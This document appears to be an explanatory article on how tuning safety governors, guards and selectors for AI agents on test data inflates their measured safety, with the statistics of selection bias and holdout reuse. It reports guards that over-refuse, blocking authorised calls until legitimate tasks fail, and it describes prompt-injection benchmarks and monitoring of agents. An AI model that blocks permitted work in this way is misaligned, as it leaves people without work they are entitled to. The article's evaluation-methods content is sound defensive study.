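# Do tuned safety selectors and governors hold up on held-out test data?

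## Safety selectors, governors and the three data splits

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file, sending an email or paying an invoice, and ordinary software carries them out. Some of those actions can do harm, so developers add a *safety layer*, which is any component outside the model's weights that checks, changes or blocks what the agent does. Developers tune the adjustable parts of this layer by looking at results. The question is whether the safety they measure during tuning holds up on tasks they didn't use for tuning.

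A *governor* is a safety layer that scores or restricts an agent's proposed actions by rules, weights or thresholds. Many authors use "guard" or "guardrail" for much the same thing. Ziegler (2026), in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*, uses "governor" for a monitor that follows an agent's steps and can warn it or block a proposed action, for instance when the agent keeps retrying something that has already failed. A *selector* is a rule that chooses among governors, settings or candidate actions, either once for a whole environment or separately for each input. A "harness" is everything around a fixed model, including its prompts, code, tools and checks.

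### The action governor in control engineering

The word "governor" comes from control engineering, where a *reference governor* sits in front of a controller and alters the target that the controller tracks. Li, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints*, introduced the *action governor*, which sits behind the controller and alters its commands. For example, when a cruise control commands an acceleration, the action governor predicts the car's state one step later and checks whether that state is in a *safe set*, which contains the states from which some sequence of commands can avoid a collision indefinitely. If it is, the governor passes the command unchanged; otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that keeps the car in the set.

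Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor*, extended the scheme to systems with bounded disturbances and placed it between a learning agent and its environment, so that the agent could explore without breaking its safety constraints. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor*, explain that this placement allows the controller to change or keep learning without a redesign of the governor.

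Governors for language-model agents keep that convenience but lose the guarantee. An action governor computes its safe set from a model of the car's motion, and it is provably safe as long as that model holds. No comparable equation describes what follows when an agent emails a spreadsheet. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) applied the control-theory approach to language-model agents in simulated driving and online shopping, but they had to learn the monitor and its corrective actions from simulated outcomes. A governor fitted to examples is only as trustworthy as the test it has passed, and that test depends on how developers split the data.

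### A toy governor and its adjustable parts

Suppose a governor chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*V(a) − w · H(a)*,

where *V* is the estimated value of the action for the task, *H* is the harm that a classifier predicts, and *w* is a penalty weight. It then blocks the chosen action if *H(a)* exceeds a threshold *t*. An agent that has to free disk space on a shared server might propose three actions:

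| Proposed action | *V* | *H* | Score at *w* = 0.2 | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole cache directory | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −1.60 |
| Delete logs older than 30 days | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Ask the server's owner | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The rule picks the cache when *w* is below 0.5, the old logs when *w* is between 0.5 and 4, and asking when *w* is above 4. The threshold *t* interacts with the weight. At *w* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.4, the rule picks the cache deletion and then blocks it, so nothing happens, even though the next-ranked action was nearly harmless.

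Published designs often reverse the two steps for this reason. The system in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first discards every action whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, then takes the most valuable of the rest, or the least risky action if none is left. It also subtracts a weighted risk penalty from the reward during training, so both *w* and *t* have counterparts in it. In robotics, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) compares a weighted sum of safety and task scores with a rule that removes predicted violations first and takes no action if no candidates remain. That rule removed every candidate at 268 decisions when there were five to choose from, and at none when there were fifty.

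The classifier matters more than either number. If it gave the cache deletion a predicted harm of 0.05 instead of 0.5, that action would beat the log deletion at every *w*, and only a weight above 12 would make the agent ask. Results can also be sensitive to the threshold. The tool-call guard in *POLAR* (2026) admits a plan if its score reaches 0.80. Raising the threshold past 0.85 would exclude 10.7% of the 979 plans it had admitted, and raising it to 0.90 would exclude a further 21.6%.

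*Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes a governor that uses seven written rules. It checks the agent's recent sequence of exploring, executing, planning and verifying steps, and inserts a corrective prompt when the pattern looks bad. Deng drew the rules from 347 records of a working agent.

A selector chooses which safety policy or guard to apply in each case. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the selector in *RePolicy* to pick the written safety policy that fits the situation from a library, because an action that is fine in a personal workspace may need approval on a shared system. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) send each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards, or to none if it looks harmless. A selector's errors add to the governor's, because a guard that applies the wrong policy perfectly can still give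 the wrong verdict.

### Fit, compare, freeze, measure once

*Tuning* is any choice influenced by measured results, including a hand edit made after reading a few failures. Developers divide their tasks into three splits to keep tuning separate from measurement. They fit rules, weights and classifiers on the *training split*. They compare candidates on the *dev split*, also called the validation split, and choose one. They use the *test split* only to measure the final choice. Data is *held-out* if no tuning decision has used it.

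Suppose the developer of the toy governor has 600 tasks, some with attacks and some without, and assigns 300 to training, 200 to dev and 100 to test. The developer fits the harm classifier on the training tasks and writes the first rules after reading what went wrong. Five values of *w* and four of *t* give twenty candidates. The developer runs them all on the dev tasks and picks the one with the best score. That score overstates the candidate's performance, since a candidate can win partly by luck on those 200 tasks. Statisticians call the size of this overstatement *selection bias*, and it tends to grow with the number of candidates and shrink with the number of tasks.

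Next the developer freezes *w*, *t*, the rules, the classifier, the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and the list of scores to report. The developer then runs the frozen governor once on the 100 test tasks. The *generalization gap* is the score on the tuning data minus the score on held-out data. If the result is disappointing, the developer can still change *w*, but the 100 tasks then become dev data and the next measurement needs new ones.

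Projects divide their data according to how they use each split. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which searches automatically for better coding agents, splits 113 tasks into 28 for training, 57 for validation and 28 for testing. Validation gets the largest share because its results guide the search. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) improves a coding agent's harness over three rounds on 20 tasks per programming language. Another 50 per language are not used to propose, score or select edits, and the finished harness runs on them once. The 20 tasks serve as both the training and dev splits, which is common when tasks are scarce.

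*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a safety layer was tuned. An AI agent edited the prompts of the three harm checkers by repeatedly reading the failures, proposing a change, rerunning a fixed evaluation that it could not alter, and keeping or rejecting the change. The aim was the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the share of unsafe cases caught and the share of safe cases passed) with false alarms on at most 1% of safe cases. The tuning used 2,200 samples from five datasets, none of them among the six benchmarks in the final evaluation. A coding model wrote the "charters" that set out each agent's permitted role. For each public benchmark, it worked from the benchmark's documentation and a development sample that did not overlap with the test tasks. The scores are therefore held-out for both the prompts and the charters, but the charters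 had a weaker test because their new tasks came from familiar benchmarks.

The term "held-out" can be misleading. *GSAR* (2026), a system for catching unsupported claims, recommends calibrating its thresholds and weights jointly on "a held-out set". That is good advice, but a set used to calibrate thresholds is a dev split, whatever it is called, and a score from it is a tuning score.

### How test data leaks into tuning

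The most obvious leak is to sweep *w* over the test split and report the best value. Ziegler ran this kind of sweep and was candid about its limits. The experiment tried three strengths of a "backoff" setting, which makes a governor intervene less after its own interventions have caused failures. Under the harshest condition, the agent finished 16 of 48 episodes without backoff, and 24, 36 and 34 with the three strengths in increasing order. All 48 episodes came from the same six tasks, run eight times each, and Ziegler had used an earlier sweep to help choose those tasks. Ziegler notes that the top two settings differ by only two episodes, that this doesn't establish a unique optimum, and that performance on new tasks is a separate question. The 36 of 48 result is therefore not an estimate of the success rate to expect elsewhere.

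Reading test failures and then editing the rules also fits the system to the test data, but by hand and with less trace. Suppose a test run shows the agent sending a payroll file to an outside address. The developer adds a rule against that address and reruns the test, which now passes. That pass counts in the rule's favour even though the rule was written from the same case. This happens without anyone sweeping a parameter or running any version more than once. The rule would not stop an attacker who used a different address.

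A developer who chooses what to report after seeing the results is also tuning. One such choice is how to count attacks that the judge model refuses to grade. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the judge sometimes refused to give a grade, mostly when the attack had succeeded. Counting each refusal as a failed attack would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence. The study resolved the missing grades and reported the range implied by the two possible counting conventions. A developer who tried both and kept the more favourable one would have lowered the reported attack success by those points without making the system safer.

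*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), on training a controller to decide when an agent should consult a stronger model, dropped development tasks that neither model had ever solved, and acknowledges that outcomes shaped the development set. It did not filter the 50 test tasks. Doing so would have raised the success rate by removing failures.

Near-duplicates are harder to spot, because test items can repeat training items with only the names changed, even when every file is in the correct split. *Ask Your Advisor* checked for overlap using task identifiers rather than split names, which catches exact repeats. Jiang and colleagues filtered near-duplicates out of their synthetic training data. Neither step helps when one generator produces all the splits. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) tuned on two classes of simulated scenario and tested on new random draws from the same two classes. It acknowledges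 that this guards against a lucky draw but not against overfitting to the generator. Some evaluations therefore keep a whole environment or data source out of tuning, as Mo and colleagues did with two of their nine sources.

### Why one score is not enough

Safety results need two scores. *Attack success rate* is the share of attack tasks in which the agent does the harmful thing, and *utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the safety layer in place. A layer that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless because the agent completes no legitimate tasks. In *The Same Zero* (2026), two defences both held attack success to zero, but the agent completed all 20 harmless tasks with one defence and none with the other.

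Less extreme cases are more typical and easier to miss. *CT0* (2026) compared guards on 32 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Without a guard, 16 of 64 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when no attack was present. One guard reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. With another, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites earlier AgentDojo results that show the same trade-off, in which a detector's false alarms reduced the utility of GPT-4o, now an old model, from 69.0% to 41.5%.

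*Over-refusal*, the blocking of legitimate requests, causes most of this damage. Of two guards in *TACT-Bench* (2026), one blocked 7.1% of the calls it checked and the other blocked 32.2%. In 101 harmless episodes, 8.1% of the total, the second guard blocked an authorised call and never let it through, and 100 of those episodes failed. Refusal can also be unsafe in itself. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that steers a car towards an obstacle at speed. If a guard blocks the agent's output without replacing it, the car hits the obstacle.

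Kachuee and colleagues combine the two scores into one objective by minimising attack success subject to utility staying above a floor. They set the floor at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval around the unguarded agent's utility. For an agent built on GPT-5.6-Terra, unguarded utility was 50.0%, which put the floor at about 47.9%. MAS-Guard passed, reducing attack success from 27.1% to 4.8% with utility at 48.4%. A rival guard, AgentDoG, reduced attack success to 13.0% but failed because utility fell to 25.5%. A small set of harmless tasks gives a wide confidence interval and so a lenient floor. The floor also has to be set before the test run, because deciding how much utility to give up after seeing the test results is a way of tuning on them.

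Some test sets cannot provide the second score. RePolicy's widest lead over the best competing system is on AgentHazard, where every case in the split is unsafe. A program that always printed "unsafe" would score 100% on that split, and Jiang and colleagues point out that such a split cannot reveal false alarms.

### A good governor and good evidence

A governor tuned on test data can still be a good one. The setting that wins a sweep over the test split may really be the best of the twenty, in which case it will protect users just as well as if the developer had found it without using the test data. But its reported score does not establish this, because a mediocre setting could have got the same score by luck on those 100 tasks.

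Deng compared 101 runs from before the governor's deployment with 246 from after it, and reports that the agent's success rate rose by 6.2 percentage points. The total, 347, equals the number of records used to develop the governor's rules, so the evaluation appears to reuse the same data. The rules may well help. Two of the three patterns they are based on also appeared in 2,000 public records from a different agent, which supports the patterns but not the reported gain from acting on them.

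When the test split has informed a selector's design, the selector needs to be tested on fresh data. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026), a robotics study, marks such selectors in its results. The better one shows a gain of 0.020 on the test split, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.076. The study labels this figure a reference result and evaluates the selector on a separate set.

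## The mathematics of choosing a governor on the test split

Suppose a developer compares twenty governors without knowing that they are all equally good. With any of them in place, the agent does something unsafe in 10% of episodes over the long run, where an episode is one run of the agent on one task. The developer tests each governor on a separate set of 100 episodes and keeps the one with the fewest unsafe outcomes.

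Each governor should produce about 10 unsafe episodes, but the count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Any one governor has a 5.8% chance of producing five or fewer. The chance that none of the twenty does so is 0.9424^20, or 31%, so the developer has a 69% chance of seeing at least one score of 5% or better. The chance that the lowest count is at least *j* is the chance that a single governor has at least *j*, raised to the twentieth power. Adding these chances for *j* = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an average lowest count of 4.8.

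The winner's unsafe rate therefore averages 4.8% on the test split but 10% on fresh episodes. The selection bias is 5.2 percentage points, so the developer would report that tuning had halved the risk when it had not changed it.

With 1,000 episodes per governor, the lowest observed rate averages 8.3%. Ten times as much data only reduces the bias to about a third, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best score among *m* equally good candidates is on average κ standard deviations from the mean, where κ is about 1.0 for four candidates, 1.9 for twenty and 2.5 for a hundred.

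### Shared episodes and real differences

The example assumes that every governor faces different episodes and that none is better than the others. Real comparisons usually break both assumptions, and the bias is then smaller. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. They study language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best, but the algebra also works for unsafe rates:

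*measured score = true score + c + η*

Here *c* is an error that all candidates share, for instance because the test tasks happened to be easy, and *η* is an error peculiar to one candidate. If *η* has standard deviation *e*, and the candidates' true scores have standard deviation *s*, the winner's score is too good by an average of

*κ · e² / √(s² + e²)*.

The shared error doesn't add to the selection bias because it moves every candidate's score by the same amount and can't change which one wins. If the twenty governors all run on the same 100 episodes and their errors have a correlation of 0.75, *e* falls from 3 points to 1.5 and the bias halves. The errors in many sweeps are more correlated than that. In the toy governor of the previous section, every penalty weight between 0.5 and 4 led to the same choice of action, so twenty settings may amount to three or four different governors.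 The shared error still matters because if the 100 episodes are unusually easy, every governor looks safer than it is. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for this error but not for the selection bias.

Real differences between candidates also reduce the bias. If the true rates vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and *e* is also 3 points, the bias under the bell-curve approximation is 4.0 points, down from 5.6 without those differences. The winner's true rate is then about 6%, so it is a better governor, though its score exaggerates the improvement. In a more extreme case, nineteen governors have a true rate of 10% and one has a rate of 1%. With 100 episodes each, the better one is selected about 98% of the time, and the bias is below 0.2 points. Selection bias is mostly a problem when candidates are nearly tied, which is common late in tuning, after the obvious improvements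 have been made.

Hu and Tang checked the formula on instructions that models had rewritten, using 600 further test items to estimate their true performance. When they picked each round's best candidate on 16 items, only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage over the average candidate remained on other items, depending on the model and task.

### A guarantee for a fixed list

The formula describes the average error, but a developer may also want a limit that the error will almost certainly not exceed for any of the candidates. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) states the standard result, which combines two inequalities.

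Hoeffding's inequality covers one governor. If its *n* results are independent and each lies between 0 and 1, the chance that their average misses the true rate by more than *ε* is at most 2·exp(−2*ε*²*n*). The union bound extends this to *m* governors, since the chance that at least one of them misses is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, 2*m*·exp(−2*ε*²*n*). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability *δ* and solving for *ε* gives

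*ε = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )*.

For twenty governors, 100 tasks and 95% confidence, the margin is 18 points. With 1,000 tasks it is 5.8 points, and 2,000 governors instead of twenty would raise that only to 7.5. The margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of *m*, the number of governors, so adding more governors widens it only slightly. The margin holds even if the governors share tasks, but only if the developer wrote the whole list of governors before seeing any result from those tasks.

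The bound is cautious because it adds up the candidates' chances of error as if no two could go wrong together. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared the errors of 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, rather than the 62% expected if their errors were independent. A bound that takes this similarity into account supports about four times as many models on the same test set. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so a fourfold increase barely changes it. Similarity reduces the average bias much more than it tightens the worst-case guarantee.

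### Why adaptive tuning is worse

Most developers tune *adaptively*, choosing each governor based on earlier scores rather than listing twenty in advance. They might test one, see an unsafe rate of 14%, add a rule, see 12%, and then decide what to try next. The third governor therefore depends partly on which tasks happened to be in the test split, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

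The union bound can still help if it covers every governor that the process could have produced. Suppose the developer makes twenty edits and learns only whether each one passed or failed. There are 2^20 possible sequences of results, and so about a million possible final governors. The margin on 100 tasks rises from 18 points to 30. If the developer sees exact scores, each result can take any of 101 values, which gives 101^20 possible final governors. The margin is then 69 points, so wide that the score provides almost no information.

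Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) report in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the number of samples needed to answer *m* questions grows with the logarithm of *m* when the questions are fixed in advance. When the questions are adaptive, meaning that each can depend on earlier answers, and are answered with exact averages, the number grows in proportion to *m*, which is no better than collecting fresh data for every question.

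A simple attack shows that this is a real problem and not just caution in the proof. Blum and Hardt imagine a contestant who guesses hidden yes-or-no labels and sees the score of each attempt. The contestant submits *k* sets of random guesses, keeps those that got more than half the labels right, and takes a majority vote among them. By luck, each remaining set agrees slightly with the hidden labels, and the vote combines these small agreements. The reported error falls below 50% by an amount of order √(*k*/*n*), although the combined guesses are still no better than chance on new data.

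This can happen without anyone cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst following a common routine. The data consisted of 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Because the attributes were unrelated to the label, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the votes of the 500 strongest. It was more than 63% accurate on the holdout set but only 50% accurate on fresh data.

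About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass that filter by chance. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, far too small to be useful on its own, but a vote over all 500 is enough to produce the 63%. A developer who tests many small rules on the same tasks and combines the ones that seem to help does much the same thing.

Ordinary tuning loops fall somewhere between the fixed list and the attack. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction in each round and kept the best one if it beat the current version on the same small set of items. When that set had 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another test, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good and tuned it on 16 items. Its score on those items rose by 12.5 points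 on a question-sorting task, while accuracy on unseen items fell by 2.2 points.

Later rounds added less bias than a simple sum would predict. Once a version had replaced the original, further replacements chosen on 16 items overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that Hu and Tang's formula gives for fresh items. They suggest that a current version that scored well by luck is harder for later candidates to beat. This limits the growth of the bias, but it may also keep a better version from replacing a mediocre one.

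### Thresholdout, a holdout set for repeated use

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to put an algorithm between the developer and the holdout set. The developer can study the training data freely but can only ask the algorithm questions about the holdout data, such as "what is this governor's unsafe rate?" The algorithm, Thresholdout, has a threshold *T* and a budget *B*, and it handles each question as follows:

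1. It computes the governor's unsafe rate on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two rates differ by less than *T*, with some random noise added to the threshold, it returns the training rate. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout rate with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

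The developer never sees an exact holdout score, only answers with noise added. This use of noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any one member. The noise ensures that changing a single holdout task would barely change the probability of any answer, so the developer can't learn much about the quirks of individual tasks or fit a governor to them.

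With enough holdout data, every answer given before the budget runs out is, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance of the true rate. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. In the simulation with random labels, Dwork and colleagues set *T* to 0.04, and the false 63% disappeared. When they gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, the analyst still found a useful classifier.

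Thresholdout can return a training score that is wrong by about *T*, so it can't distinguish governors whose scores differ by less than that. A developer who writes rules from training failures will also use up Thresholdout's limited budget quickly, because those rules work better on the training tasks than elsewhere, and each large gap between the two uses one unit.

### The Ladder, a leaderboard that shows only clear improvements

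Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning contests, where entrants submit many times and mainly care about their best result. It needs no training score, only a step size *η*:

1. It scores the new candidate on the hidden test set.
2. If the error is lower than the best displayed so far by more than *η*, it displays the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
3. Otherwise, it displays the old best again.

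If the step is 5 points and the displayed best is 20%, a governor that scores 17% leaves the display at 20%, and one that scores 14% changes it to 15%. When the display doesn't change, the developer can't tell whether the governor was slightly better or much worse, which removes most of the information that the majority-vote attack relies on.

The displayed best error rate can fall by more than *η* at most 1/*η* times, so it changes rarely. Few different histories are therefore possible, and the union bound has to cover far fewer governors. After *k* adaptive submissions, the displayed best error rate is within order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true best, with high probability. The Ladder gives no estimate for the other candidates.

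Because the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of tasks, halving it takes about eight times as many tasks, compared with four times for a fixed list. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to between five and six times by adding random noise to the comparisons and displayed scores. The noise also weakens an attack Hardt found on the original Ladder, which shifts each submission so that the displayed score keeps changing. Several developers working on the same test set need more tasks, because each receives separate feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of tasks the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

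Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step size from the data. It compares the new candidate with the previous best task by task, and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. Suppose two governors disagree on 8 of 100 tasks. If the new one is right on 6 of these and wrong on 2, it improves by 4 points against a standard error of 2.8, and the displayed score changes. If it is right on 5 and wrong on 3, the improvement is only 2 points, and the displayed score stays the same. This version suits small test sets better, but Blum and Hardt describe the test as a heuristic, and their proof doesn't cover it.

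### Whether agent test sets are large enough

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) reveals even less about the test set. The developer learns only whether each governor passes or fails, and stops after a small number of passes. If the developer stops at the first pass, every earlier answer was "fail", so the developer could in principle have written the same sequence of governors in advance by assuming that each would fail. The sequence therefore counts as a fixed list, and the ordinary union bound applies.

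The table compares the procedures at the same target, an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The figures come from substituting that target into each published bound, with the most favourable step size for the Ladder and a budget of one for Thresholdout.

| Procedure | What the developer sees | Test tasks for 20 governors | Test tasks for 10,000 governors |
|---|---|---|---|
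| Fixed list | All scores, once the list is final | 335 | 645 |
| Generic Holdout, stopping at the first pass | Pass or fail | 335 | 645 |
| New tasks for every governor | Each exact score | 6,700 | 6.45 million |
| Same tasks every time | Each exact score | 9,300 | 7.9 million |
| Ladder | Clear improvements only | 28,000 | 51,000 |
| Thresholdout | Training score, or a noisy holdout score | 1.1 million | 2.1 million |

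These numbers are sufficient for the proofs, and the real errors are usually much smaller. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their simulation than their theorem requires. But agent test sets of a few dozen to a few hundred tasks are far too small for the guarantees of Thresholdout or the Ladder. For twenty governors, either method needs more data than testing each governor on newly written tasks would. The Ladder is worth using when an automated search makes thousands of attempts.

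Relaxing the settings doesn't make Thresholdout work on a small test set. With 100 training and 100 holdout tasks, a governor with a true unsafe rate of 10% on both would show a gap of more than 4 percentage points between the two measured rates about a third of the time. With a threshold of 0.04, these chance differences would use up the budget. A threshold high enough to prevent this would hide most of the improvements a developer hopes to find.

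The pass-or-fail approach is more practical. Suppose a governor passes only if it has no unsafe outcomes on the test tasks, and the developer will try at most twenty governors, stopping at the first pass. With 117 independent tasks, the chance that any governor with a true unsafe rate of 5% or more passes is below 5%. Testing a single governor once would require 59 tasks for the same guarantee. The developer must not read the transcripts of failed runs, because they reveal much more than "fail". This is a real drawback, since developers learn what to fix from failed runs, and they need separate dev tasks for that.

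A developer can also tune freely and keep a small set of tasks for a final audit. Hu and Tang scored the original and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. The audit makes the reported gain more accurate, but it doesn't improve the choice of version. Over complete runs, none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried for accepting a new version beat keeping the best scorer.

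When tasks are too scarce for a separate audit, a developer can split them repeatedly, choosing on one part and scoring on the other, as nested cross-validation does. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this for prompts that an automated search has already shortlisted. In its tests on mathematics and law questions, the usual practice of scoring the winner on the data used to select it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Part of that gap is a real difference between the best prompt and the average one rather than selection bias, because the reference is a weighted average over the shortlist. With the paper's settings, a prompt that scores 30% gets only slightly more weight than one that scores 20%. The method requires a frozen shortlist and tasks that the search did not use, so it can't correct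 scores from a test split that has already guided the search.

### Zero failures in a small test

Even a test that nobody has reused can support only a limited claim. Suppose a developer freezes one governor, runs it once on 35 new tasks and sees no unsafe outcomes. If the true unsafe rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^35, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/35), or 8.2%. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the unsafe rate is below 8.2%.

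The *rule of three* approximates the 95% upper limit on the failure rate as 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses it to plan a few hundred runs for each condition meant to support a claim of a damage rate below 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that exactly 299 failure-free trials are needed to claim a rate below 1%, and 2,995 to claim a rate below 0.1%. The widely used AdvBench set has 520 prompts, so a test on it with no harmful outputs gives a limit of 0.57%.

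Whether a result counts as a pass depends on both the confidence level and the tolerance. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying the reliability of trained control policies, calculates that about 45 clean episodes are enough to certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, 59 are needed. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), an evaluation protocol, gave the verdict "safety confirmed" after finding no false alarms among 20 components. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate was 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance set beforehand.

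Choosing the governor on the same 35 tasks weakens the claim further. A governor with a true unsafe rate of 10% has a 2.5% chance of completing all 35 tasks without an unsafe result. Among twenty such governors with independent results, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. To account for choosing among twenty governors, the developer can divide the 5% error allowance by twenty, which raises the upper limit on the true unsafe rate from 8.2% to 15.7%.

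The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. Kaur points out that safety benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates, so one success makes the next more likely. If the 35 tasks are five rewordings each of seven attacks, and the governor treats all rewordings alike, the developer has seven trials and the limit is 35%. Running the same tasks several times gives a better estimate of how often the governor fails on those tasks, but provides little information about other tasks.

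Finally, the limit applies only to tasks drawn the same way as the test tasks. Kaur notes that without some assumption linking test tasks to actual use, a clean test puts no limit on the harm rate in actual use. For example, if a governor passed 3,000 tasks in which the malicious instructions arrive by email, that result would put no limit on how often it fails when they arrive in a calendar invitation.

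## How complex a selector the available data can support

The previous section's union bound depends on how many candidates a developer compares, but the flexibility of each candidate matters too. A selector that decides separately for each input can copy any fixed choice or improve on it, but it often does worse when data is limited.

Suppose governor A gets 80% of tasks right and governor B gets 70%. Both are right on 60% of tasks, only A on 20%, only B on 10%, and neither on the remaining 10%. A perfect selector would score 90%. A selector that picks the right governor in a share *p* of the tasks where only one is right scores 60% + 30% × *p*, so it beats always using A only if *p* exceeds two thirds. If *p* is 60%, the selector does better than chance but scores 78%, which is below A's 80%. A training set of 100 tasks would include only about ten in which B was the better choice.

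### Four classes of selector

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, try to work out from the data how fine-grained a selector should be. They study models that can answer a question directly, look up evidence first, pass the question to a stronger model, or abstain. They call the selector a *controller* and define four classes, given here with examples from a safety layer:

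- A *fixed action* treats every input alike, for instance by sending every proposed action to the same guard.
- A *partition router* sorts inputs into a few groups and uses one action for each, such as one guard for email tasks and another for file tasks.
- An *instance-level controller* computes a score from the features of each input and decides from that.
- A *prior-gated controller* first consults a separate source of information, such as a list of approved recipients, and falls back on a simpler controller when that source is inconclusive.

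Each class contains the ones before it, so with unlimited data a finer class can never do worse. With limited data, the first thing to check is how much any selector could gain over the best fixed action. This gain is at most the share of inputs on which some other action does better, multiplied by the largest possible improvement on a single input. In one text-message spam dataset, that share was 0.9%, so a selector could gain almost nothing.

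The next check is whether there are enough examples to tell if an instance-level controller helps. The theory analyses a simple one, which answers directly except on the lowest-scoring share *q* of inputs, where it falls back on another action. Let a correct direct answer cost *L_r*, a wrong one *L_w* and the fallback *L_a*. The fallback pays off if the share of wrong answers in the low-scoring group exceeds

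*α_min = (L_a − L_r) / (L_w − L_r)*.

If a wrong answer costs 10, asking a person costs 2 and a correct answer costs nothing, the break-even share is 20%. The number of examples needed is then

*n_min = 2α(1 − α) · log(2/δ) / (q · β²)*.

Here *α* is the score's AUC, the probability that the score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The margin *β* is *α* − *α_min*. The logarithm is natural. *δ* is the acceptable probability that the measured gain has the wrong sign, which would make a harmful controller look helpful or the reverse.

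Only about *qn* of the *n* examples fall in the low-scoring group, so a proportion measured on that group has a variance of roughly *α*(1 − *α*)/(*qn*). The formula comes from requiring *n* to be large enough to keep the error below *β*. Because *β* is squared in the formula, halving *β* quadruples the data needed.

FOLIO, a logical reasoning benchmark, has *α* = 0.687 and *β* = 0.053. With *q* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.05, the numerator is 2 × 0.687 × 0.313 × 3.689 = 1.586 and the denominator is 0.3 × 0.053² = 0.000843, which gives about 1,880 examples. (Jiang and colleagues get 1,898 from unrounded inputs.) FOLIO has only 203. For the same calculation to give 203, the margin *β* would have to be about 0.16, three times its actual value.

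The table gives the loss for the best controller of each class on four benchmarks. Lower is better.

| Benchmark | Examples | *n_min* | Fixed action | Partition router | Instance-level controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (logic) | 203 | 1,898 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 23 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 |
| A-OKVQA (questions about images) | 1,145 | 45 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 |
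| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | no positive margin | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |

On FOLIO, the router did better than the fixed action, but the instance-level controller did slightly worse. The instance-level controller did best on HallusionBench and A-OKVQA, where the amount of data far exceeded the threshold, though its lead on A-OKVQA was about the size of the variation between random seeds.

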